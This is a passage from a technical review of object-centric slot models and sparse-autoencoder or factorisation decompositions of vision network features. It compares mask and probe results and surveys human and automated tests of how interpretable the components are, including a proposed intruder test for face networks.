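The two ordinary DINOSAUR models differ only in the number of slots. On COCO, going from 7 slots to 35 halved the FG-ARI and lowered the mBO by 5 points. On PACO, the same change raised the mBO for objects by almost 5 points. The PACO photographs are all from COCO, so the mBO moved in opposite directions largely because the annotators outlined different things. PACO's outlines presumably include more small objects, which seven slots would merge with their surroundings.

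Some of the gain on PACO may come from using more masks rather than from the network. For each object, mBO takes the best of all the predicted masks, so having more and smaller masks can help with small objects. On MOVi-E, going from 11 to 24 blocks raised even the grid's mBO from 14.7 to 24.3. Comparing grids of 7 and 35 blocks on PACO would show how much of the improvement a grid could match.

Seitzer and colleagues found a similar pattern on COCO, where seven slots worked best for categories and 9 to 11 for separate objects. In their example pictures, too few slots grouped related objects, too many split individual objects, and the best number depended on how crowded the photograph was. FG-ARI can be higher with fewer slots even when a scene has many objects. On MOVi-E, which has 11 to 23 objects per scene, DINOSAUR scored 79.3 with 11 slots and 65.1 with 24, because the spare slots split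 objects.

One remedy is to adjust the number of slots for each photograph. Chatzisavvas and colleagues merge the two slots whose regions overlap most, and repeat until no overlap exceeds a threshold. Adding this step to DINOSAUR's training raised its category mBO from 38.8 to 42.8 on COCO and from 51.2 to 55.3 on PASCAL VOC, another set of photographs. Switching off the extra slots instead left the PASCAL VOC score at 51.2, which suggests that the merged slots held useful information about the same object.

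They leave FG-ARI out of their comparisons because it gives higher scores to masks that cover too much. On MOVi-E, merging doubled FG-ARI from 32.2 to 64.1, an increase they consider misleading. The large drop in FG-ARI with 35 slots may therefore exaggerate how much worse those masks are.

Merging slots can correct a split object, but the merging threshold still determines how finely objects are divided. If one slot covers a mug's body and another covers its handle, merging them helps someone looking for mugs but makes handles harder to find.

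### What the slots leave out

A mask shows only where a component is. People hope that the slot also encodes what the object is and what it looks like. Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in the Slots* by connecting slots to language models and asking the models questions about photographs. For comparison, they gave the same models the ungrouped patch features from which the slots were computed.

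The table shows results for Vicuna, a language model with 7 billion parameters. GQA consists of general questions about photographs, and POPE consists of questions about whether a named object is present. In RefCOCO, the model has to locate an object from a description. FT-DINO and GLASS are newer slot models than DINOSAUR.

| Visual input | GQA | POPE | RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrouped DINOv2 patches | 63.1 | 86.8 | 67.4 |
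| DINOSAUR slots | 56.8 | 82.6 | 35.5 |
| FT-DINO slots | 56.5 | 82.3 | 45.1 |
| GLASS slots | 56.8 | 82.4 | 39.7 |

Slots did worse on all three tests, with by far the largest gap in locating objects. The general pattern was the same with other language models, apart from a few small exceptions on another benchmark.

The limited capacity of a few slots, compared with hundreds of patches, seems to explain little of the difference. Increasing FT-DINO from 7 slots to 64 raised its POPE score only from 82.3 to 83.7, and with 144 slots it scored 83.2.

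Dey and colleagues then kept FT-DINO's seven masks but replaced each slot with the average of the original features inside its mask. A simple classifier named the object's category correctly 61.2 per cent of the time with these averages, up from 49.1 per cent with the slots. The masks therefore covered useful regions, but the slots lost some of the information in them. For DINOSAUR, the same replacement made almost no difference (62.8 per cent either way), so the loss depends on how a model computes its slots.

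Dey and colleagues also argue that ungrouped features separate objects better than slots do. They tested how well each method could tell whether pairs of patches from COCO photographs belonged to the same object. For medium-sized objects, a probe that compared patch features was right 79.6 per cent of the time, against 76.9 per cent for FT-DINO's slots and 76.7 per cent for DINOSAUR's. The probe's lead over FT-DINO was larger for small objects, but FT-DINO did better on large ones.

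This comparison favours the ungrouped features, because the probe had learned from human-drawn outlines in another set of images and the slots had not. It shows that a trained probe can extract information about objects from the features, but a method without labels might not be able to. The results on language tasks do not have this problem, since every input went through the same training with the language model.

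### Evidence in favour of slots

Dey and colleagues also found evidence that good masks are useful. FT-DINO's masks are better than DINOSAUR's by the usual scores. When both sets of masks were used to average the same original features, FT-DINO's led to better answers on all three benchmarks in the comparison, though by only about half a point on POPE. In another experiment, the researchers blacked out everything in the photograph that the question did not mention. This raised the POPE scores of two existing models by 1.2 and 3.2 points, so isolating the right objects can help even when the features are good.

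Dey and colleagues also discuss a 2026 study by Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, who found that slots remained competitive with ungrouped features while giving the language model far less to process. Judgments of whether slots succeed can therefore depend on how much one values a short description.

Robot planning links masks to usefulness more directly. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how an action would change the slots, and used the predictions to push a T-shaped block to a target in a simulation. They varied only the slots, which they took from different stages of a slot model's training. The success rate rose with mask quality, correlating at 0.96 with FG-ARI and 0.94 with mBO. On a second task, the benefit levelled off early.

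The slots from later stages may also have improved in other ways, so the masks may not have caused all of the gain. When Nazirjonov and colleagues changed the objects' appearance, the slot model kept the highest success rate, but a model with ungrouped pretrained features was nearly as robust. These simulated scenes are also much simpler than photographs.

Slots can also make edits cleaner. Chatzisavvas and colleagues removed textured objects from rendered scenes by deleting their slots. When several slots shared an object, deleting one left traces, but merging the slots first removed the object completely in the examples they show. This test comes closer to measuring readability than an overlap score does, although the researchers judged the edits themselves.

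### Do the pieces have to match human outlines?

The pieces may be meaningful despite the low scores on PACO, because those scores depend on how annotators divided the objects. As Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues point out, a chair can be one object, or a back, a seat and four legs, or many small surfaces. Reconstruction error does not favor any of these divisions, but annotators have to choose one. A network that separates the front of a cushion from its side would get no credit if the annotators had outlined the whole cushion. Using 35 slots had opposite effects on COCO and PACO, which shows how much this choice can matter.

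Pieces can also be useful without matching the outlines. Of all the slots tested, the top-down model's part slots led to the best captions in the main experiment and the highest accuracy on GQA, 48.6 per cent compared with 47.5 per cent for DINOSAUR with seven slots. Yet fewer than 3 per cent of the annotated parts had a matching mask.

This is a reasonable defence of the slots as a description of the image, but it does not show that they are parts, because features can be useful to a language model without corresponding to parts. Ungrouped patches did better still on both tasks, with 49.3 per cent on GQA, and they are a regular grid of small squares. Their features draw on the rest of the image, but the squares do not divide an object such as a chair into its parts.

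The defence must not also excuse block masks, since one could explain away any mismatch by appealing to another level of detail. A fairer test would compare the pieces with outlines at several levels, from groups of objects down to small parts, and count a match at any level. It would score a grid with the same number of blocks in the same way.

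## Does summing features instead of pixels give readable components?

Slot models such as DINOSAUR reconstruct the features of a pretrained network, but they still use masks to divide the photograph. Other methods write the features as a sum without masks. Some apply non-negative factorisation to the features, and most of the recent ones use an autoencoder with a very long code in which nearly every number is zero.

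### Components that are not pictures

Each layer of an image network produces a grid of locations, each with a list of numbers called features. Suppose the grid is a strip of four locations with the features (4,0), (4,0), (0,2) and (0,2). One component could have the direction (1,0) and the amounts 4, 4, 0 and 0, while the other has the direction (0,1) and the amounts 0, 0, 2 and 2. Multiplying each direction by its amount at a location and adding the results gives that location's features exactly.

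Because these components are not images, researchers show them indirectly, either by displaying the amounts as a heat map over the photograph or by collecting the images and patches where the amounts are largest. *ConceptScope* (2025) uses such heat maps as coarse outlines.

A heat map shows where a component is but not what it means. The amounts 4, 4, 0 and 0 look the same whether the component means fur, the colour brown or the left side of the picture. Examples where the component is strongest give a better idea of its meaning, but viewers still have to guess what they have in common. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that guessing from examples can fail for components that are not confined to one place. Even a compact heat map does not prove that the information came from the highlighted area, because the features at one location can depend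 on the whole photograph.

### Factorising the features of an image generator

Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) factorised the features of image classifiers and used the result to locate regions that several photographs share. *PandA* (Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to image generators, where one can change a component, run the remaining layers and see how the image changes.

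Let Z be a table of the features for one image, with a column for each location. PandA approximates it as

Z ≈ AΛPᵀ.

Each column of P is a map over the grid, which the researchers call a part. Each column of A is a direction, which they call an appearance. Λ lists how much of each appearance every part has in this image. A and P are the same for all images, and only P has to be non-negative.

The researchers tested this rule by removing it, and also tried two versions of PCA for grids of numbers.

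| Method | Resulting maps |
|---|---|
| PCA, with height and width factorised separately | Too restricted to follow the shapes of regions |
| PCA, with all locations together | Spread over the whole image |
| PandA without the ban on negative values | Spread over the whole image |
| PandA with the ban | Local regions that do not overlap, such as facial parts |

The last two rows differ only in the ban, so the ban made the maps local. The researchers judged the maps from pictures, but the mathematics also explains the result. Training minimises

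Σ |Z − AAᵀZPPᵀ|²

over the images. As with linear autoencoders, rotating the maps does not change the error, because P appears only in the product PPᵀ. But a rotation usually creates negative values, so the ban rules out most mixtures. Minimising the error also pushes the maps towards being orthogonal, and non-negative orthogonal maps cannot overlap. The method thus nearly guarantees separate maps, while the features determine where the borders fall.

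A few maps gave regions as large as a whole face, while more maps gave smaller regions such as eyebrows and teeth. Because all images share the maps, the faces have to be aligned. For unusual poses, an optional step adjusts the maps to follow the face in one image while keeping the appearances fixed.

Oldfield and colleagues also tested edits to the eyes, nose and mouth, each on 10,000 generated faces. They divided the change outside the chosen region by the change inside it, so a lower score means a more local edit. PandA scored between 1.04 and 1.17, while the best of five other methods scored between 1.24 and 1.87, depending on the edit. Some of this advantage comes from PandA's design, which changes the features only where the map is active. The edits are still better evidence than heat maps alone, because they show that a map over the eyes can be used to change the eyes.

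The researchers identified some appearances as skin, sky and background, which are materials or categories rather than parts. They found a background appearance in all five generators they studied. On generated dogs, its heat map overlapped with reference masks by 0.65 on average, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method, although another network, not people, made the reference masks.

Oldfield and colleagues did not factorise the features of an untrained generator. The method itself favours separate regions, so that control would show how much of the regions' shape comes from what the generator learned.

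### Long codes with few active numbers

A sparse autoencoder describes the features x at one location as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + z_m d_m,

where b is a constant, the d's are learned directions and the z's are non-negative amounts. The set of directions, called a dictionary, is usually overcomplete, meaning that it has more directions than x has numbers. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, typically used five times as many.

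The encoder computes the amounts with a single layer, which replaces negative results with zero. A common training loss is

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ z_k,

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Other versions keep only the K largest amounts and set the rest to zero. Without some such rule, a code longer than x could simply copy it.

For example, suppose the direction (1,0) stands for stripes and (0,1) for a bird's belly. A striped belly with the features (4,3) needs amounts of 4 and 3, which total 7. Adding the direction (0.8,0.6) to the dictionary reduces the total to 5, because 5 × (0.8,0.6) = (4,3). The penalty therefore favours a separate component for a combination that occurs often. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists such merging among the known failures, along with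 the reverse, in which one concept splits into several components.

The loss contains no spatial constraint. It counts every location as a separate example, so shuffling the locations of the computed features would not change the loss. If a component's heat map covers one compact region, it does so because the image network computed similar features for neighbouring locations.

The components can also cancel each other, because their directions can contain negative values. Fel and colleagues measured how often components with opposing directions were active together. The score was 40 for a sparse autoencoder with the penalty, 136 for one that kept the K largest amounts, and 0.005 for semi-non-negative factorisation.

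### Parts, textures, categories and positions

The kinds of components researchers have found depend on the layer. In CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, *VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports position, colour and simple textures in early layers, objects in middle layers and whole scenes in late ones.

Some components look like parts. In DINOv2, the successor to DINO, Fel and colleagues found separate components for the ears, faces and paws of rabbits. They also found one for the shadows of dogs, one for the edges of petals, and one that was active on barbers but not on their clients. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) found recognisable aircraft structures in a network that classifies aircraft, but some components had several meanings and their locations were coarse.

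Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025) studies SDXL-Turbo, a network that generates images from text. The paper's sparse autoencoder has 10,240 components. Many represent objects, and others represent actions such as hugging or positions such as the top border and the four corners. Painting the "fighting" component between two animals made them face each other and bare their teeth, so changing a component that is not a part can still have an understandable effect.

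These components were often too narrow to be useful individually. No single one captured a complete cat's head, although a blend of several did. Goodfire therefore used non-negative factorisation to group the components separately for each image, usually into three to eight factors. An automatic labeller named the three factors of one picture "background trees", "galloping horse" and "grassy field". Before fitting the factors, Goodfire removed the position components because they tended to produce stripes along the borders. The final regions therefore depend partly on this choice as well as on the network.

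Most of these examples come from people looking at selected pictures. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic test instead. A language model read captions of image patches, described what activated a component, and used its description to predict the component's activity in other images. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

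Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although the reconstructions explained 89 to 99 per cent of the variance, so accurate reconstruction did not make the components easy to describe. But the test may underestimate how readable they are, because the captions describe squares of a four-by-four grid and leave out much of the information available to the network.

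### Comparisons with older methods

Fel and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with PCA, clustering and non-negative factorisation. Ordinary non-negative factorisation requires non-negative features, so they used two variants that also accept negative ones. They also proposed an archetypal autoencoder, in which every direction must be a weighted average of real feature vectors. In the version in the table, directions can deviate slightly from such an average.

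The figures are for DINOv2. Agreement between runs is 1 if two runs find the same directions. The last column comes from a separate test on pictures that each combine four objects.

| Method | Variance explained (%) | Agreement between runs | Objects detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | – | – | 76.8 |
| PCA | – | – | 79.8 |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 67.4 | 0.925 | 83.0 |
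| Convex non-negative factorisation | 55.5 | 0.933 | 76.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder with penalty | 83.9 | 0.710 | 80.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder, K largest | 89.5 | 0.542 | 81.4 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3 | 0.927 | 94.5 |

Ordinary sparse autoencoders reconstructed the features much better than the factorisations did, but they detected objects no better than semi-non-negative factorisation. For each object, the researchers chose the component and threshold that best indicated whether it was present. The sets contained 9 to 20 objects. If all objects are equally common, always answering "absent" is right 56 per cent of the time with 9 objects and 80 per cent with 20. Scores near 80 per cent may mean little, but the archetypal version's 94.5 per cent is clearly better.

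The test also provides little evidence about parts. Each dictionary had only as many directions as there were objects, so it was not overcomplete. The researchers pooled the features over the whole picture, which removed their locations, so a component could pass by detecting a gem anywhere in the picture.

### Do two training runs find the same components?

Fel and colleagues compared two runs by pairing the directions from one with those from the other to make the average cosine as high as possible. The average was 0.54 for the autoencoder that kept the K largest amounts. As a first approximation, they interpret a value of about 0.5 to mean that half of the components remained and the rest were new. But the average would also be 0.54 if every direction turned by about 57 degrees.

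The archetypal version's high agreement may not come only from its constraint. The published pseudocode starts each direction at one of a fixed set of cluster centres instead of at random, so runs that use the same centres start from the same place. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) reports that Brzozowski and Chung have since traced the stability to the starting point and to the score used to measure stability.

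Two components can point the same way but respond to different patches, so Li compared the effects of removing each one. He trained five sparse autoencoders from different random starts in each of three settings, using DINOv2 and SigLIP, another network trained on images and text. He sampled components from each autoencoder and paired each with its match in every other run, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. He then measured how removing each component changed the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first.

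Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when the second autoencoder had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches. Many components therefore had a real counterpart in another run, but in at least one setting most did not.

Li also gives a formula for the mismatch at the layer where he removed the components:

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how closely their amounts agree across patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With r = 1, c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.9, the mismatch is 0.29, so a pair can exceed the limit of 0.25 even when its directions are almost the same. This calculation gave a different result from the full test for at most 1.3 per cent of pairs in any setting.

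*Beyond SAEs* (2026) also uses agreement between runs as its main criterion, because nobody knows the true components of CLIP or DINOv2. A component that recurs across runs is a better candidate for explaining the network, but a component representing the top border of the image could recur in every run without being part of any object.

### Do random networks score as well?

A control can randomise either the network that supplies the features or the autoencoder that decomposes them. Randomising the network tests whether the components reflect anything it learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applies this network control to language models with up to 7 billion parameters.

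Automated scores for how well descriptions fitted the components were similar for trained and random networks in the largest models, but lower for random networks in the smaller models. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced every word's input with fresh noise, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure. The components of random networks mostly responded to one or a few words. In trained networks, components became less tied to single words in later layers, a difference that the scores did not reflect. One possible explanation is that the text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve.

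No equivalent experiment seems to exist for an image network with random weights. The available image studies keep the trained network and randomise the autoencoder, which tests whether training the autoencoder helps. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares trained and random autoencoders on four layers of CLIP, using pictures that activated rare components to different degrees. Some trained components were clearer in two of the layers, but many were ambiguous in the other two, and the difference from random components was not always sharp. The paper reports no scores for this comparison.

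The main experiments were on language models and restricted parts of the autoencoder during training. When the directions had to stay within about 37 degrees of their random starting points, the automated readability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for full training. Scores for editing the model's knowledge were also about equal, at 0.73 and 0.72. However, these directions could still move a good deal, and when they were completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.55 and 0.56. Training may therefore still matter when the usual scores differ little, though high scores do not show that it found the right components.

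Klotz and colleagues found a clearer difference on CLIP and DINOv2. They matched components, or small groups of components, to attributes that people had annotated, such as a striped belly. They then used pairs of synthetic images that differed in one attribute to check whether the matched components switched on or off as expected. Of the scores they examined, only the scores from these two tests reliably separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less accurately when an attribute changed, so finding a matching component among thousands is weak evidence on its own.

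These results show that training the autoencoder matters, but they don't show how much the image network's own training contributes. An untrained image network would probably preserve some information about colour and position, so components for red patches or the top border might appear in it too. A component that responds to barbers but not to their clients would be much harder to get without training the image network.

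## Can people read the components when tested?

Researchers chose most component labels, from Joneidi's eyes and mouths to the rabbit ears in DINOv2, by looking at their own pictures. Other researchers have asked outsiders to name a component, find the item that doesn't belong, predict what activates a component, or recreate a target by adjusting the components' controls. These experiments used models other than Joneidi's, but they show which tests people can pass without understanding a component.

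### Why a caption is weak evidence

The person who writes a caption usually knows what the method should find, so they can easily label a dark smudge at eye height as an eye. They also choose which pictures to print. Joneidi's figures show the original photograph first, then five components, then their sum, so a reader who has just seen the face can match a blurred patch to an eye by its position alone. The figures contain no plain crops for comparison.

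Asking outsiders removes the first problem. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a study that recruited 16 students with no specialist knowledge, to reduce the researchers' own bias. The students looked at features of an image network and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable. These answers show whether people feel they understand a feature, but people can be mistaken about that.

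The choice of pictures also matters. Raters usually see only the inputs that activate a unit most, but *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that a label should fit the unit's activity on all inputs. If a component responded most strongly to open mouths and moderately to white collars, the label "mouth" would fit all the top-ranked pictures but not the lower-ranked pictures of collars.

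A stricter naming test includes wrong answers among the choices. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026), 32 participants saw the five images that most activated each of 15 features. They chose among a label from the paper's new method, a label from an older method, a random label and "none of the above", and they preferred the new method's labels to the older method's. But the researchers had selected only features that the two methods labelled differently, so the result compares the methods and does not measure what share of features people can name.

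When people name the components themselves, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends measuring their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two people each answer "eye" half of the time and "mouth" the other half, they will agree on about 50 per cent of components by chance. If they agree on 75 per cent, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

### Spotting an intruder

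An intruder test doesn't require anyone to name the components. People see several examples of one component and one example of something else, and pick the odd one out.

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, devised such a test for topic models, which describe documents as mixtures of topics. The probability of a word in a document is

p(word) = Σ p(word | topic) × p(topic),

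so a topic model is also an additive decomposition, and like non-negative factorisation it allows no cancellation. Each trial showed the five most probable words of a topic and an intruder, in random order. The intruder was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so people could not spot it just because it was rare. Guessing gives one correct answer in six.

The researchers tested three kinds of model with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight paid online workers completed each set of trials. The correlated topic model usually predicted the words of unseen documents best, but people did worst with its topics. One topic from another model contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was part of the topic.

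A better statistical fit therefore did not mean that people could read the topics more easily. The test itself may explain part of this gap, because an intruder score always depends on where the intruders come from. Chang and colleagues point out that when topics are correlated, the intruder may come from a closely related topic, which makes it harder to spot.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test with images in *CRAFT*. Their method takes random crops of photographs from one class, such as chain saws, and applies non-negative factorisation to a classifier's features for those crops. Each trial showed five crops from the same class, four from one component and one from another. The 36 participants with machine learning expertise found the odd one out 70 per cent of the time, and the 37 without it 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing.

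The researchers also split components into finer ones, using an earlier layer of the classifier. Scores rose to 75 and 67 per cent, but only the second increase was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.043).

These scores are far above chance, so the crops in a component clearly have something in common, though not necessarily a part of the object. The chain saw components included an engine and a blade, but also vegetation and jeans. A method that only sorted crops by colour might also score quite well.

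Fel and colleagues also tested whether the components were useful. Participants studied a classifier's decisions along with explanations, then predicted its decisions on new photographs. The table shows their average percentage accuracy over three sessions.

| Task | No explanation | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, with a biased classifier | 62 | 94 |
| Leaves that non-experts find hard to classify | 75 | 86 |
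| Two kinds of fox | 60 | 52 |

CRAFT helped a great deal with the first task, but on the third, neither it nor any of the other methods did better than no explanation. People can recognise what a component contains without being able to predict what the network will do with it.

### Predicting what excites a component

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people could predict what excites single units in nine image networks, rather than components learned by a decomposition. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new images excited it more. More than 1,900 people took part, and 30 judged each of the 767 units.

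People chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time, where chance was 50 per cent. They did no better with any newer network than with GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old. But the new images came from the extremes of each unit's range. In a repeat with two of the networks, the researchers took them from the 99th percentile instead, and accuracy dropped sharply. People had learned what a unit's most extreme images look like, but much less about how it responds to other images.

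Even the 80 per cent figure overstates how well people can read the units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test after replacing the strongly exciting examples with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to 50 per cent, but it was 60.0 per cent for one network (62 participants) and 53.6 per cent for another (46 participants), presumably because people could still rule out an image that resembled the weak examples. The first network had looked more readable, at 83 per cent compared with 80, but it was only 23 points above its own baseline, while the second was about 27 points above.

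Colin and colleagues therefore designed tests without a wrong option to eliminate. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and showed people examples and heat maps for each feature. Some participants clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 377 people and about 13,400 responses.

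| Network | Trained on | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

A click on a pixel with average activity scores 50, and one on the most active pixel scores 100. People felt most confident about DINOv2's features, but they clicked least accurately and agreed least with each other on them. This mismatch is a good reason to distrust captions and "yes, maybe or no" ratings.

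The best predictor of readability was how concentrated the heat maps were. Across the six networks, concentration had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click score and 0.82 with agreement. The scoring rule slightly disadvantages concentrated features, so it does not explain these correlations. If 80 per cent of pixels are less active than average, clicks on random pixels score only 35. However, a habit of clicking on the main object might raise scores, and a group that clicked without seeing the examples would provide a baseline.

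This correlation is weak support for spatial masks. It comes from only six networks, and Colin and colleagues measured concentration with Hoyer's formula, which ignores the positions of pixels. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar relationship across individual units and found no reliable one. Most importantly, the six networks had learned where to be active, which a fixed mask does not require, so the correlation may not hold for fixed masks.

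### Rebuilding a target

In the last kind of test, people control the image themselves. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, showed participants a target image and a second image that a decoder generated from a code. Participants moved sliders, one for each number in the code, until the two images matched closely enough. They could skip the target after trying for 30 or 45 seconds, depending on the images.

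The first experiment used simple shapes and curves with known factors, such as size and position. Thirty of its 90 online participants did the rebuilding task, and the others did simpler tests. The second experiment used handwritten digits and had 105 participants in groups of 15. The table shows results for codes of five numbers.

| Images | Model | Targets rebuilt (%) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
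| Shapes | Autoencoder | 15 | 6.5 |
| Shapes | Variational autoencoder | 51 | 8.1 |
| Shapes | Decoder that receives the true factors | 75 | 8.9 |
| Digits | Autoencoder | 38 | 15.5 |
| Digits | Variational autoencoder | 40 | 16.2 |
| Digits | Variational, with a penalty for dependent codes | 62 | 25.4 |
| Digits | The same penalty, plus digit labels | 73 | 20.8 |

Reconstruction error was a poor guide to what people could use. For both kinds of images, the plain autoencoder had the lowest error, but people rebuilt the fewest targets with it. The exception was the true model on the curves, which had no error and was also the easiest to control.

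Among the unsupervised models of digits, the penalty for dependent codes seems to have helped most, though the highest score came from a model trained with labels. When ten students thought aloud during the task, they often gave similar names, such as "rotation" or "thickness", to the numbers in the labelled model, but they could name very little in the plain autoencoder. One student understood some controls physically but could not put them into words, so a test that relies only on names can miss some readable components.

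The simpler tests failed to measure whether people understood the components. Participants saw example images and had to say whether one number in the code was low, medium or high. On the curves, they were right 81 per cent of the time with the plain autoencoder and 65 per cent with the true factors. They could match pictures without thinking about what the number controlled, and the autoencoder's examples happened to be easy to match.

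Joneidi's weights σ could serve as sliders, but people might then succeed without reading the components. Suppose the components x̂_i are orthogonal and the target has the weights τ_i. The squared error is then

Σ (σ_i − τ_i)² |x̂_i|².

When components are orthogonal, as PCA's always are, the best position of each slider does not depend on the others. A person could therefore finish in a single pass by moving each slider until the images stopped getting closer. Ross and colleagues saw people resort to this kind of trial and error when they did not understand a model. A fair version of the test for the face networks would ask people to choose a slider and a direction before seeing the effect.

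### Do automatic judges agree with people?

Human tests are expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. Chiaburu and colleagues compared their automatic test, which uses captions of image patches, with 16 people on two features. The model's scores and the people's scores had a correlation of 0.62 on 14 images, but with so few images the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

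The language model also predicted the features better than people did. For a feature that responds to branches, it scored 0.66 and people scored 0.51. For one that responds to water, it scored 0.88 and people scored 0.63. Its scores might therefore rank features roughly as people would but still overstate how readable the features are.

Another automatic score measures how consistently a feature responds to one kind of image. It also agreed with people in a large study, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). But when Chiaburu and colleagues computed both scores for 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset, the two did not correlate. Two scores can each agree with people on some features and still disagree with each other on others, so neither can safely replace human testing of a new method.

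Language models can also over-interpret a component. *LatentLens* (2026) found that its judge more often reported associations where there might be none when given whole sentences instead of single words. For components of language models, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns that structural shortcuts in the test data can inflate automatic scores.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses a language model to pick out the intruder among five pieces of text, so the test needs no written explanations. The four genuine examples all come from the same tenth of the component's range of activity, and the test covers both weak and strong activity. A test with human participants could choose its examples the same way.

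### Are faces a fair test?

Whether people accept a component as a part also depends on how they visually divide shapes. The psychologists Donald Hoffman and Whitman Richards proposed in 1984 that people divide a shape where its surface creases inwards, as it does between the nose and the cheek. The middle of a forehead has no such crease, and a Gaussian mask has no border. People might not treat a softly faded patch as a part even if it lies over one.

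Faces raise a further difficulty because people seem to remember an upright face partly as a whole. In experiments by Tanaka and Farah (1993), people learned the names of several faces and then had to say, for example, which of two noses belonged to one of them. They did better when they saw each nose in the whole face than alone, although the rest of the face was the same in both options. They had no such advantage with scrambled faces, upside-down faces or houses.

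Participants had to say whose nose it was, so they may well have recognised it as a nose. The result still makes faces a doubtful test case for parts, because a component that changes the whole expression may suit human perception better than a separate mouth does. Photographs of houses, with doors and windows as the parts, would make a useful second test set.

### A test for the face networks

A human test of Joneidi's claim needs four conditions: PCA, unconstrained branches, masked branches, and masked crops with no learning. The crops use the same masks as the branches, so both have the same information about location.

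A five-choice intruder test suits this comparison, but showing the component images themselves would not work. With PCA, four of the five pictures would be nearly identical, so the fifth would stand out even if the pattern were meaningless. With masks, the fifth would stand out because its bright area would be in a different place from the other four.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a test on proteins, where marks show which stretch of each example activates the component. The intruder gets marks copied from the component under test, so their positions reveal almost nothing about which example is the intruder. This would not help with aligned faces, because the position of a patch almost determines which feature it shows. Moving the faces and editing them would work better.

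1. Take photographs of people who were not in the training set, and shift each face by a random distance of up to ten pixels.
2. Decompose the shifted photograph, double one component and add the components up again.
3. Shift the edited face back, so that all faces line up on the screen.
4. Show five people, each before and after the edit. Four edits double the same component, and the fifth doubles another component from the same decomposition.

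The participant picks the edit that does not belong. A branch that follows the eyes will change the eyes in all four faces, while a fixed crop will change a slightly different part of each face. A lighting component can also pass, since people see its effect on the whole face. All edits should have the same total squared change, or people may choose the strongest. The test should also include masks narrower than Joneidi's, so that a ten-pixel shift clearly changes what a crop covers.

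Success would show that people see what the four edits have in common, but not that "mouth" is the right name for it. To test the name, researchers could give it to one group and a random name to another, then ask both groups to pick the matching edit from five. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar measure, which is people's accuracy with an explanation minus their accuracy without one.

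People who guessed would find 20 intruders in 100 independent trials on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. Thirty correct answers would be 2.5 standard deviations above that average, and guessing would produce 30 or more only about 1 per cent of the time.

The trials have to be independent, and five components from one network are too few for that. Suppose people always recognise one component and guess at the other four. With 20 trials for each component, they would get about 36 of the 100 answers right (20 + 16), which is four standard deviations above chance, even though they can read only one component in five. Training 20 networks with new random starts and new masks would give 100 components, and a different person could judge each one. PCA has no random start, so its variation would have to come from different training photographs.

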